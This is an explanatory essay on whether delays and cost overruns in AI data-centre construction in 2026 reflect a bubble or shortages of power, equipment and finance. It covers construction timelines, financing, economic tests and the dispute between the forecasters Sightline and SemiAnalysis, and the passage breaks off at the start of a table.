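# Do delays and cost overruns in AI data-centre construction point to a bubble or to shortages?

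## How an AI data centre is built and paid for

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies are spending more on these centres in 2026 than in any earlier year, and many are late. Four American companies account for much of the capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. These plans total up to $740 billion. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the total above $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. AI explains most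 of the growth, though some of the money goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Sightline Climate, a data firm, warned in February 2026 that up to half of the data centres due to open that year might be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Yet the firm also counted record additions in 2025 and expected 2026 to beat them. Some analysts read the delays as a sign that investment has exceeded what users of AI will pay for. Others blame shortages of power equipment, materials, labour and permits. Either cause can leave a data centre unfinished, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how data centres are built and who finances them.

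### From land to working chips

Data centres are usually measured by the power they can draw, and the largest now reach a gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, which is roughly the demand of a million American homes. The chips sit in tall cabinets called racks. A standard rack from the chip designer Nvidia holds 72 AI processors and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips and release the heat outdoors through large chillers. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, which is typical of the largest data centres, requires about $32 billion for construction and computers, a few thousand building workers and around two years of work.

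A developer first checks possible sites for power, fibre-optic cable, flood risk and zoning, which takes two to six months, the recruitment firm LVI Associates (2025) estimates. The local authority then has to permit the use of the land and, after that, the building. A site that burns gas for its own electricity usually needs an air-quality permit as well. A typical duration for permitting would mean little, because one county may approve in months what another refuses. The law firm Faegre Drinker advises clients to start talking to officials and residents well before they file anything, and its *Building a Data Center Is Hard* (2025) notes that a project can succeed or fail at this stage.

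Power is usually the slowest part. The developer asks the local utility for a connection, and the utility studies the extra load, plans any new transmission lines, orders equipment, builds a substation and obtains its own approvals. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that this process took 12 to 18 months in the United States in 2022 and four years or more by 2026. The four-year figure comes from the property firm JLL. Its competitor CBRE estimates two to four years for the main American markets, according to the trade magazine Area Development. Many developers now avoid part of the wait by generating power on site, most often with gas turbines. Abilene started that way, with a grid connection to come later.

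While the utility works, the builder can put up the shell (the foundations, frame, walls and roof). Lovely says this takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets. Electricians and pipefitters then install transformers, switchgear (the large switches and breakers that route and cut off current), backup generators, pumps and chillers. Engineers test everything under load before the computers are installed. Epoch AI, which tracks the largest sites by satellite, assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time for the interior work, the racks and the network. It pushes the date back if the images show no cooling or power equipment in place.

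Published building times vary widely, largely because they cover different periods. Sightline's "typical build" of 12 to 18 months covers construction only. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) measured from the start of construction to the first full gigawatt and found a range of 1 to 3.6 years. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts from the land purchase and gives a total that can exceed four years. A company that announces a new site in 2025 for opening in 2026 may be counting only construction time when the whole process, starting with the land purchase, is just beginning.

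Chips are the largest expense in an AI data centre and the last to be bought. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that each gigawatt of server power costs about $44 billion, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to land, building, power and cooling. Buyers have good reason to wait, since a chip in a warehouse earns nothing and quickly becomes outdated. Amazon's managers have said that the company typically buys servers "a few months" before a data centre opens (Bryant, 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*). A construction delay can therefore postpone hardware spending that is about twice the cost of the rest of the data centre.

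This matters when spending falls short of plan. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft lowered its planned spending for the year by $5 billion and blamed late deliveries of capacity by outside suppliers. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, had just grown 48% in a year, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). Someone who saw only the lower spending figure might have mistaken it for a sign of weakening demand.

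Several of these jobs run at the same time, so the opening date depends on the longest chain of them, which project managers call the critical path. In an invented but realistic project, the developer buys land and applies for a grid connection in the same month. Permits take 10 months, the shell 20, and the interior work, testing and racks another 5, so the building could be ready in month 35. The grid connection takes 48 months, so the site opens in month 48 and the builders have 13 months to spare. If the steel arrives three months late, the site still opens on time, but if the substation is three months late, the opening is too.

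If the developer buys gas turbines that can run from month 30, power arrives 18 months sooner. The site opens only 13 months sooner, in month 35, because the building is not ready until then. Late steel, which would not have delayed the opening before, now does. An input can therefore be scarce without holding up a given project, and relieving the worst shortage may only mean that the next one causes the delay. Waiting can also cost money even when the schedule has time to spare. Lovely warns contractors about the finished building that no utility is ready to connect, on which somebody is already paying interest.

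### Who pays whom

People and businesses that use AI pay an AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and all the other spending ultimately depends on what these customers will pay for. The AI company rents computing from a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon or Microsoft) or a neocloud. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips and rely heavily on borrowed money. The cloud company may lease its building from a developer, which borrows against that lease to pay builders and the makers of transformers, turbines and chillers.

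Each link in the chain has its own contract. At the top, the London neocloud Nscale has agreed to supply Anthropic with computing worth $44.6 billion. Further down, CoreWeave rents space from the developer Core Scientific at Denton, Texas, and other sites. In such leases, the landlord usually pays for the building and its basic systems, and the tenant pays for the computers. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* forecasts that the landlord's part will cost a global average of about $11.3 million per megawatt (a thousandth of a gigawatt) in 2026. The computers can cost up to $25 million per megawatt more. JLL expects the industry to need roughly $870 billion of new debt by 2030. At the bottom of the chain, equipment makers ask for money in advance. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power systems now commonly prepay 10 to 15% to hold a place in the queue.

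Hyperscalers build many data centres for themselves, lease others, and rent capacity from neoclouds, which makes them both customers and competitors of the neoclouds. According to Fitzgerald, Meta has taken a 20% stake in projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. Other investors are providing most of the construction money.

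Contracts determine who bears the losses when a project runs late. A developer that has borrowed $5 billion at 8% owes about $33 million a month in interest, whether or not it is collecting rent. Construction contracts often include liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance that the builder owes for lateness. The law firm Bracewell (2026) describes tying these damages to events on the critical path, since delays elsewhere may do no harm. Leases can protect landlords and lenders by preventing the tenant from getting out of the lease, though Bryant stresses that the protection varies from one document to the next. At Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus delayed by a gas pipeline, the software and cloud company Oracle may be able to defer its rent but still seems to owe some payments to the financiers. Nscale is more exposed, because Anthropic may be entitled to end their contract without paying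 anything if Nscale misses its delivery dates. A transformer shortage could therefore ruin a neocloud even if its customer still wanted all the chips it had ordered.

### Late, over budget, cancelled or never begun

Headlines tend to group delayed projects with cancelled ones, though the two have little in common and the difference matters a good deal to a lender. Stacker's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) asked in its title why nearly half of all planned projects were "delayed or canceled", and Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, wrote of projects that would open late "or may never be built at all".

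A data centre is delayed if it starts work after the date its owner gave, so the length of a delay depends on the promised date as much as on how long construction takes. The developer DataOne aimed to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site for Nebius in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took ten or eleven, which they say was still very fast for the industry. Large sites also open in stages, so a campus can open its first building on time and still be years from completion.

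A cost overrun is a final cost above the budget for the same work. A budget increase is not necessarily an overrun, because it may pay for more work. The four companies' spending plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in October, but the totals alone don't show how much of the increase was for additional capacity and how much was for higher prices.

A project is cancelled when someone abandons it after it has taken real form, and the effect depends on who withdraws. Epoch AI records that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene after construction had begun on the campus. But a tenant's departure does not by itself end a site, because the landlord can look for another tenant. Developers who expect to lose a local vote often withdraw and file again in a county more likely to approve, so a cancelled site and a new one may be the same project. Sightline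 was tracking only nine cancellations when it issued its warning about delays.

Some announcements never became projects. In June 2025 APR Energy, a power company, announced a possible 400-megawatt campus in Texas with a first phase in early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer and customers. A year later there had been no further news. Knuhtsen and colleagues count a project as likely to go ahead once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a definite source of power and approved permits. They also look for deposits on equipment with a long lead time, the wait between order and delivery. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells forecasts built on this kind of sorting, so it has an interest in calling cruder counts worthless. The rule is still sensible, because a press release costs almost nothing to issue and its failure is weak evidence about either the supply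 of transformers or demand.

### Bottleneck and bubble

A bottleneck is an input that limits output because nobody can expand its supply quickly. A high price alone does not make an input a bottleneck. If builders can get more concrete next month by paying extra, concrete is expensive but does not delay construction for long. A maker of large electrical equipment, however, may need two or three years to add production, and until then a higher price mostly changes who gets the next unit.

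A bubble exists when investment and asset prices depend on future income that will not arrive. This can happen even when the technology is useful, because the income may come too late to service the debt or may go to companies other than the ones that borrowed. Nobody can observe future income, so a claim that there is a bubble is always partly a forecast.

A bubble and shortages can coexist, and people in the industry connect them. In Foley's *2026 Data Center Development Report* (2026), a law firm's survey, 63% of respondents expected a market correction before 2030. Daniel Farris, a partner at the firm, attributes much of the talk of a bubble to the "Gold Rush mentality" around securing power. Foley considers a correction more plausible than a bubble on the scale of the dot-com years. Bryant mentions that some experts think bottlenecks help the boom, because they keep computing capacity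 from outrunning demand and raise the earnings of everyone selling something scarce.

A shortage and a bubble can exist at the same time. Suppose, in another invented example, that companies plan 100 GW of data centres, that there are only enough transformers for 40 GW, and that users will eventually pay for 60 GW. For now, because of the transformer shortage, most projects are late, every finished site fills at once and rents are high. But investors who have priced the shares and loans on income from 100 GW are also in a bubble, and they may not find out until the transformers arrive.

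## What a shortage, a fall in demand and a bubble would each look like

Rents can help distinguish a shortage from a fall in demand, but a count of late projects cannot, because both reduce what companies build. If builders cannot get electrical transformers, less computing capacity opens and the customers who want it bid up the rent, whereas if customers lose interest, owners have to cut rents to fill the space they have.

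### The price-and-quantity test

In a hypothetical market for computing, builders supply 30 GW at a rent of $3 per chip-hour, and customers use all of it. Each extra dollar of rent adds 10 GW of supply and reduces demand by 10 GW. If a shortage of power equipment cuts what builders can offer by 10 GW at any given rent, the market settles at $3.50 and 25 GW. If there is no shortage but customers want 10 GW less at any given rent, it settles at $2.50 and also 25 GW. The amount supplied and used falls by 5 GW in both cases, so only the change in rent distinguishes the shortage from the fall in demand.

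Adam Shapiro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, used this reasoning to split American inflation into supply-driven and demand-driven parts. In *Decomposing Supply and Demand Driven Inflation* (2022), he divided consumer spending into 136 categories, such as air travel, and used a statistical model to predict each category's price and quantity every month from the previous 12 months of both. He labelled a category demand-driven that month if price and quantity were both above the forecast or both below it, and supply-driven if one was above and the other below. He then added up the price changes under each label, weighted by the categories' shares of spending. In *How Much Do Supply and Demand Drive Inflation?* (2022), he attributed about half of the rise in inflation at the time to supply and a third to demand, and left the rest unassigned.

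The method gives the expected result for higher interest rates, which should reduce inflation by reducing demand. Shapiro found that an unexpected tightening by the central bank lowered the demand-driven part of inflation by 1.5 percentage points over two years, but had no statistically clear effect on the supply-driven part.

But the rule's label shows only which force was stronger, as Shapiro acknowledges. If the shortage in the invented market removes 10 GW while demand falls by 5 GW, the rent rises to $3.25 and the quantity drops to 22.5 GW. The label is then "supply", and nobody could tell from those two numbers that demand had also fallen. If demand falls by 10 GW instead, the rent stays at $3 and the test gives no answer.

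The result also depends on the baseline used to judge new capacity. Builders added a record amount in 2025 but may still add less in 2026 than they planned. If rents are rising, a comparison with the previous year points to strong demand and a comparison with the plans points to a shortage, and both can be true. Company plans are a poor baseline, though, because builders who always promise too much will always appear to face a shortage.

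A shortage of one good can raise demand for its substitutes. Shapiro found that when the supply of oil fell, the price of fuel oil rose and people bought less of it. For propane, kerosene and firewood, price and quantity rose together, which the rule counts as higher demand. The same may be true of gas turbines. Developers who cannot get a grid connection buy turbines instead, so turbine prices and sales both rise because of a shortage of grid connections.

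The test's biggest weakness for detecting a bubble is that it covers demand at only one link in the supply chain at a time. Transformer makers sell to builders, who spend investors' money, so a bubble raises the price and quantity of transformers just as a sound boom would. theCUBE Research's *The AI Bubble Won’t Burst Because AI Fails* points out that some of the money also circulates within the industry, because cloud companies invest in AI companies, which then commit to renting computing from cloud companies. Only payments from customers outside this circle, such as banks or manufacturers, count as final demand.

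### Four explanations for a late data centre

Lenders can refuse to fund a sound project, and some opening dates were never realistic, so we need to compare at least four explanations. The table shows how each alone would affect five things that outsiders can observe. Vacancy here means the share of finished data-centre space that has no tenant.

| Explanation | Equipment prices | Computing rents | Vacancy | Cancelled orders | Borrowing costs |
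|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Rise | Rise | Low | Few at first, then many when supply improves | Little change, except for builders who owe penalties for lateness |
| Falling final demand | Fall, after a lag | Fall | Rises | Many, and buyers do not reorder elsewhere | Rise, most for owners without tenants |
| Scarce finance | Level off or fall | Hold or rise | Low | Many, mostly from companies that rely on debt | Rise first, even for projects with good tenants |
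| Unrealistic announcements | No change | No change | No change | Few, since nobody ordered much | No change |

No single column distinguishes all four cases. Scarce inputs and scarce finance both keep rents high, so one needs equipment prices and borrowing costs to tell them apart. Scarce finance and falling demand both bring cancellations and more expensive loans, so rents are the most useful way to distinguish those two. Equipment prices are a late signal of weak demand, because a manufacturer with two years of orders in hand can keep raising its prices for some time after customers have begun to lose interest in AI.

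Rents are also an imperfect sign of demand, because they can fall when newer chips do the same work more cheaply. According to theCUBE Research, Nvidia says its Rubin generation can cut the cost of running a model to as little as a tenth of the cost on the previous generation, Blackwell. Owners of Blackwell chips might then have to charge less even while usage rose sharply. theCUBE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* therefore treats rents and use falling together as the clearest sign of a glut. It also distinguishes a site that is waiting for power, which has a construction problem, from one that has power but stands half idle, which has a demand problem.

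The table has no row for a bubble because whether one exists depends on future income. The analyst Azeem Azhar, whose framework Fortune (2025) described, looks for a bubble using five indicators: economic strain, industry strain, revenue momentum, valuation heat and funding quality. Late construction is not one of the five. A growing bubble can look exactly like the first row, with expensive equipment, high rents and no vacant space. It would resemble the second or third row only once it had started to end.

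A shortage can also hide a bubble, because "constrained supply can look like unlimited demand", as theCUBE Research warns. Memory chips are its best example. In one quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Micron shipped only a few percent more bits of memory than in the quarter before, but its average price per bit rose by more than 60%, which accounted for nearly all of the growth in its memory revenue. Customers paid those prices, so the demand was real, but the figures don't show what they would pay if memory were plentiful.

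The firm's arithmetic gives some idea of how much profits could depend on prices. Suppose that companies invest $500 billion and want to earn 15% a year on it, or $75 billion. If they keep 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit, they need $250 billion of revenue a year and have costs of $175 billion. A 30% fall in rents would then wipe out the profit even if every chip stayed busy, so full data centres today do not show whether the investment will be profitable. The calculation ignores taxes and replacement chips.

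### Duplicate orders

Orders become unreliable in a shortage, although they seem to give an earlier signal than rents because buyers place them years before a site opens. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, modelled a manufacturer whose output is uncertain. If orders exceed output, the manufacturer divides its output among buyers in proportion to the size of their orders.

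Suppose ten builders need 10 transformers each, and the factory can make only 50, which it divides in proportion to orders. If they all order what they need, each gets five. A builder who orders 20 while the others order 10 gets nine. The others can work this out, so they also order 20, and everyone is back to five. The factory now has orders for 200 transformers, though the builders need only 100.

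Lee and colleagues proved that buyers in their model order too much because it is rational, without any panic. Buyers limit their orders because the factory might make more than expected and leave them with the surplus. Free cancellation removes that risk, and Lee and colleagues conclude that orders placed in a shortage may have "little or even negative" value as information.

Buyers can also place duplicate orders, asking several suppliers for the same goods and keeping only one order. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, a second 1997 article by the same three researchers, describes several cases. When computer makers expected a shortage of memory chips in the 1980s, they ordered from several manufacturers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. Hewlett-Packard rationed a popular laser printer and could not tell which of the extra orders were genuine. It lost millions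 of dollars on surplus stock and unnecessary capacity when resellers cancelled. Motorola's case shows that a supplier's profits are not proof of demand. Phone distributors that feared a shortage ordered far too much in late 1994, and Motorola reported record quarterly earnings in January 1995. Its shares fell almost 10% once investors realised that dealers still had the phones in stock.

There is also statistical evidence beyond these anecdotes. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* used records of 3,251 products over 1,370 days from a supplier and its 73 stores. When the supplier ran short, the stores rushed to build up stock, which increased the study's measures of distorted ordering by a modest 6 to 19%. A developer who may lose years of rent because a transformer is missing has more reason to over-order than a shop that may run out of one product, but we can't say how much more.

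Long waits for delivery distort orders even when buyers don't deliberately over-order. A buyer who sees sales rise expects part of the rise to last and orders enough to cover the whole wait. Lee and colleagues give a formula for this effect. If half of any rise in demand carries over into the next period, the variance of orders (a measure of how widely they swing) is 1.75 times the variance of sales when delivery is immediate, and about 2.8 times when the wait is three periods.

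The closest parallel in the data-centre industry is the request for grid power, which companies sometimes file with several utilities at once (MacCarthy, 2026, *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*). Stricter contracts help to discourage inflated orders. Lee and colleagues describe one in which the buyer gives a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% after four weeks and by up to 15% four weeks later, and is then bound by it. The prepayments that makers of on-site power systems now ask for should have a similar effect, although a developer might still choose to lose a deposit rather than go a year without rent.

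Cancellations are hard to interpret because buyers cancel their duplicate orders when a shortage eases, so the order book can shrink quickly while final demand stays the same. Knowing whether a buyer who cancelled took delivery from another supplier helps distinguish this from a fall in demand.

### Overbuilding when construction is slow

Even if every order were genuine, builders as a group could still build too much, because they base their decisions on today's rents but their data centres open years later. Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, studied this pattern among owners of dry bulk carriers, which carry coal, ore and grain. When ships were earning well, second-hand prices rose and owners ordered many new ones, but returns afterwards tended to be low. In their model, this happens because owners expect a rise in demand to last longer than it does and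 take too little account of the ships their competitors are ordering at the same time.

Suppose customers want 10 GW more data-centre capacity than exists, and a site takes three years to build. Rents stay high for those three years. Each year, developers take the high rents as proof of demand, ignore what others have started and start building 10 GW. When the first 10 GW opens, it meets the demand, but another 20 GW is already under construction. If sites take five years to build, that surplus is 40 GW. Demand may grow enough to fill it, and real developers don't ignore their competitors completely.

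Delays can thus make overbuilding worse by keeping rents high while more projects start. Construction times also tend to lengthen when many firms are building at once. *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping* (Kalouptsidi, 2014) models this pattern in shipping. If output is capped instead, so that factories can equip only 5 GW a year however many sites developers start, the 10 GW gap closes over two years, and developers whose sites are still bare ground can stop.

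Some differences between data centres and ships lower the risk from overbuilding, and others raise it. Many data centres have a tenant before construction begins, so a surplus would hurt the tenant first. A handful of hyperscalers account for much of the spending and watch one another's plans closely, but they may still build too much if each fears falling behind. A shipowner can lay up a vessel and wait for the next boom, whereas AI chips lose much of their value within a few years.

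### Whether bottlenecks restrain a bubble

Some analysts argue that that cap on output protects the boom. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, contends that investors in past bubbles built far ahead of demand because nothing slowed them down. It says power limits now force AI developers to build only as fast as the grid allows, which makes stranded buildings less likely. The asset manager Janus Henderson argues that much of the supposed overbuilding will never happen, because forecasters count every request in the utilities' queues. Based on what builders can physically deliver, it considers too little capacity the main danger. The consultancy McKinsey, in *Powering AI*, also considers overbuilding unlikely and a short-term lack of power likely.

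Morgan Stanley, whose estimates MacCarthy quotes, forecasts a shortage. It expects global demand for new data-centre capacity to be about 56 GW in 2027, against supply of 51 GW. For 2028 it expects demand of 86 GW and supply of 68 GW, so the gap grows from 5 to 18 GW. Jordi Visser of 22V Research, quoted in *AI's $8 Trillion Buildout Is Not A Bubble* (2026), estimates that companies have completed only 12 to 18% of a projected $8 trillion build-out.

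These figures are weak evidence because they rest on the assumption that the demand exists. Visser's percentage is reassuring only if somebody needs the full $8 trillion of infrastructure, which is the point in dispute. Morgan Stanley also forecasts an American power shortfall of about a third through 2028. Bryant explains that the bank compares the available power with the power needed to run all the chips it expects manufacturers to sell, and those sales are orders from companies in the supply chain. Too few sites for these chips would also mean a surplus of chips, and Bryant warns that stock-market expectations for chip shipments could prove too optimistic for that reason.

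Others reply that bottlenecks only postpone a glut. MacCarthy accepts that there is a shortage today but still expects companies to build more than customers will need, as happened with railways and the early internet. Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, was more tentative. In a note quoted by Fortune (2025), he called a glut a "key risk" that could bankrupt some owners. According to theCUBE Research, buyers have little choice while supply is short, so nobody learns what they would pay in an open market. As one bottleneck clears, another takes over (chips, then memory, then power), so it takes longer to find out, and meanwhile companies keep signing contracts and borrowing.

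In the firm's main forecast, this continues through 2027 or longer, and the risk of a break is greatest in 2028 and 2029. The firm also describes a soft landing, in which usage grows fast enough to absorb the new capacity as prices ease. The dates are an analyst's judgement, and the firm concedes that power delays could push the break into the 2030s.

The economist Paul Krugman suggests that a power shortage could itself burst the bubble. In *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?*, he imagines it ending "with smog and brownouts". This is plausible for companies that have borrowed heavily, since they owe interest whether or not their sites have power.

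The effect of a shortage depends largely on whether it limits what companies commit to or only what they finish. A developer who owns a field and a place in the grid queue can drop the project at little cost if demand disappoints. Hyperscalers that buy servers only a few months before opening keep some of the same freedom. For these companies, a shortage does curb overinvestment. It offers little protection to a neocloud that has already borrowed and signed leases, or to shareholders who have paid for growth that needs far more power than anyone can supply. Shortages may well prevent large numbers of data centres from standing empty and still leave investors with large losses.

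### How much an observation should change a belief

An observation is evidence for a bubble only if it is more likely with a bubble than without one. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 40% chance of a bubble. Suppose also that widespread construction delays are 90% likely with a bubble, because everyone is building at once, and 80% likely without one, because transformers are scarce anyway. Out of 100 imaginary worlds, 40 would have a bubble, and delays would occur in 36 of those and in 48 of the other 60. A bubble would therefore exist in 36 of the 84 worlds with delays, or 43%, so news of delays would raise that person's estimate by three percentage points.

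If computing rents were 60% likely to fall with a bubble and 10% likely to fall without one, they would fall in 24 of the 40 bubble worlds and 6 of the 60 others. Seeing them fall would therefore raise the probability of a bubble from 40% to 80%. How much the probability changes depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 90 to 80 for delays and 60 to 10 for falling rents.

The numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If better chips often push rents down in healthy markets, so that falling rents are 30% likely without a bubble, the probability of a bubble rises only to 57%.

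The same method applies when rents do not fall. On the original figures, rents do not fall in 16 of the 40 bubble worlds and 54 of the other 60, so the estimated probability of a bubble drops from 40% to 23%. But those figures assume that a bubble would lower rents fairly soon, and in a severe shortage rents would probably hold up with or without a bubble. If the chance of a fall is only 10% with a bubble and 5% without one, steady rents reduce the probability only to 39%. High rents are therefore weak evidence against a bubble while the shortage lasts.

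## Counts of announced, started and finished projects

Analysts disagree on how many data centres are late. For 2026, one firm expected up to half of planned capacity to open late, while another hardly changed its forecast. Both could be right, because they started from different lists of projects.

### Sightline's forecast

The most quoted estimate comes from Sightline Climate, which sells market data to utilities, energy companies and investors. Its first quarterly data-centre outlook, published on 24 February 2026, covered 777 sites larger than 50 megawatts that developers had announced since the start of 2024, totalling 190 GW. About 140 of these, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due to open worldwide in 2026. Sightline Climate (2026) found that only about 5 GW of this was under construction, and it found no progress beyond the announcement for the other 11 GW.

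The forecast that 30 to 50% would be late was an extrapolation from the year before. Analyst Olivia Wang (2026) reports in *Data center outlook* that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 slipped, and another 10% of projects moved their opening dates "without much notice". Wang told Latitude Media (2026) that the 2026 projects would have a harder time, because developers had probably planned the 2025 projects two or three years earlier, before labour and equipment became so scarce. It is unclear what the 26% measures, since Wang's text applies it to capacity but Latitude Media applies it to a count of 110 projects. The two measures can differ widely because a late 1 GW campus has as much capacity as twenty late 50 MW sites but counts as only one project.

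Few developers publish schedules that outsiders can check. QTS, a large developer, does, and about a quarter of the nearly 5 GW it had announced since January 2024 was still under construction after missing a promised date of end-2025. Amazon and Meta do not share their timelines. Sightline can hardly count a project as late if the company never gave a date, so its figures probably reflect the developers that disclose more about their schedules.

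The forecast still implied that more capacity would open in 2026 than in 2025. If 30 to 50% of 16 GW slipped, between 8 and 11 GW would still open in 2026. Axios reported that nearly 6 GW had opened in 2025, so even the lower figure would be an increase of about a third.

It also fits poorly with Sightline's other numbers. The firm estimates that construction takes at least 12 months, so a site where work had not started by late February could not open by December. Only the 5 GW under construction could then have opened in time, and the other 69% of the total would have been late. Either Sightline had missed some construction or its forecast was too optimistic.

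### How delays became cancellations

Sightline wrote about delays, but it headed the outlook "half of 2026 pipeline may not materialize". A hurried reader could easily take that to mean cancellations, and Hiar allowed for the possibility of cancellations on the first day.

The figure spread five weeks later, when Bloomberg published an article on 1 April about America's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. It used Sightline's US numbers, which showed 12 GW due in 2026 and about a third of that under construction. Wilkins (2026), in *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*, summarised the article as saying that about half of the year's American sites would be delayed or cancelled. Wilkins credits the newsletter writer Ed Zitron with noticing Sightline's research first.

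Other outlets added their own errors. TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* merged the American and worldwide totals into "12-16GW" of American capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026) turned a forecast into a past event in its headline, though the article's text kept the word "projected". TechSpot (2026) presented the worldwide figures as American and gave the capacity with no sign of progress as 16 GW, whereas Sightline's figure was 11 GW. Tech4Gamers' *50% Of The AI Data Centers In The US Are Cancelled* omitted the delays entirely. It also gave 4 GW as the total existing capacity of the United States, apparently after misreading the figure for sites under construction.

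Articles also kept repeating the numbers after they were out of date. In late July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) described them as a recent outlook, with 5 GW still "currently under construction". In October, Stacker was distributing the "delayed or canceled" version in an article by ProLift, a company that moves heavy equipment.

The change of wording matters more than the wrong totals for judging demand, because a cancellation may mean that the tenant lost interest, and Sightline had found only nine cancellations.

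### The SemiAnalysis rebuttal

SemiAnalysis, whose clients include large technology companies and investors, replied on 18 June. Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that, for its headline figure, Sightline had measured the delays against the wrong total.

Knuhtsen and colleagues objected first that Sightline's list left out much of the real construction. They compared it with the output of a model trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images. On sites they were building for themselves, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more capacity under construction than the 5 GW Sightline had found, and other developers were building many more gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues inferred that Sightline mostly follows big public announcements, which often come from inexperienced developers. Sightline's description of its method gives this some support. Its list covers sites announced since 2024,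 so it may well omit a campus that a hyperscaler announced in 2022 and is still extending.

They also objected that almost all of the supposedly late capacity was at such an early stage that no careful analyst would have expected it in 2026. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW to open that year, but satellite images show no work on the site. Cloudburst planned to open 50 MW of a 1.2 GW campus in 2026, but some public estimates counted the entire 1.2 GW as due. SemiAnalysis expects early-stage projects to open in 2028 or later, so its 2026 forecast doesn't change when they fail to open that year. Over the six months to June, its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for hyperscalers' own sites and by less than 5% for rented sites.

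The proportion of capacity reported as late can vary greatly depending on which projects are counted. Suppose 16 GW is due in a year and 8 GW of it is late, a rate of 50%. If 7 GW of the late capacity never had land, permits or power, excluding it leaves 9 GW, of which 1 GW, or 11%, is late. The rate would also fall if the original list had missed 10 GW that hyperscalers were building, of which 1 GW was late. Adding that capacity to the original 16 GW would make 9 GW of 26 GW late, or 35%.

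An analyst who sorts the projects after the deadline can produce almost any rate this way, because it is easy to decide that a failed project was never real. The 11% is informative only if SemiAnalysis identified the 7 GW as speculative before the deadline. SemiAnalysis says it did, but only its clients can see the full list.

The rebuttal has other weak points. A forecast may hardly change because it is accurate or because the forecaster is slow to notice problems. Knuhtsen and colleagues cite as a success their prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, but in June, with the year only half over, the prediction had matched the company's guidance rather than an actual result. They also blame the figures on "vibe-coded" forecasts, which an AI model compiles from press releases with little checking, but offer no evidence that Sightline worked this way. Sightline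 does use AI to gather its data, but it also uses analysts.

They also accept that serious projects slip. They expect Oracle's campus in New Mexico to get its first power in 2029, though Oracle told investors in June that customers would have it in the first half of 2027. They claim that opposition often kills speculative proposals but seldom stops a well-funded project that is already under way. For example, about a dozen states had bills to freeze data-centre construction by April 2026. Maine came closest to a statewide ban, but it had less than 5 megawatts planned, and the governor vetoed the bill.

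Sightline does not seem to have answered SemiAnalysis directly. In June it renamed itself Currence, and its founders, Zou and Taylor, wrote in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that "roughly half of announced US capacity will never get built". This differs from the February claim, which was about lateness in a single year. It also brings the firm closer to SemiAnalysis, which has long treated most early announcements as speculation. Currence's new product scores more than 1,000 announced data centres on eight "credibility factors", the kind of sorting SemiAnalysis had found missing. Like SemiAnalysis, Currence therefore now benefits when customers distrust announcements.

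Other firms' figures suggest that Sightline's February forecast did not just reflect which projects it had listed. In April the satellite-analysis company SynMax judged almost 40% of American projects to be at risk of falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. The Register reported that in June the investment bank Jefferies found only 12 of the 24 GW due in the United States in 2026 under construction. Jefferies counted twice as much American capacity as Sightline and still found that work on about half of it had not started. In October Bryant cited a Currence figure that half of the large projects announced for the year had yet to break ground. Those projects have no chance of opening in 2026, and the dispute is mostly about whether anyone should have expected them to.

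### How much is under construction

Published totals of data-centre capacity under construction differ almost ninefold, although construction sites, unlike plans, can be seen from the air. The property firm JLL counted over 35 GW in North America at the end of 2025, according to GlobeSt's *North American Data Center Vacancy to Remain Zero for Several Years* (2026), and Steele (2026), in *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, gives 66 GW for the middle of 2026. The mid-year report from JLL's competitor CBRE, *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026), gives 7.5 GW. The research firm BloombergNEF counted 15.9 GW in the United States in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*.

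| Who counted | Under construction | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
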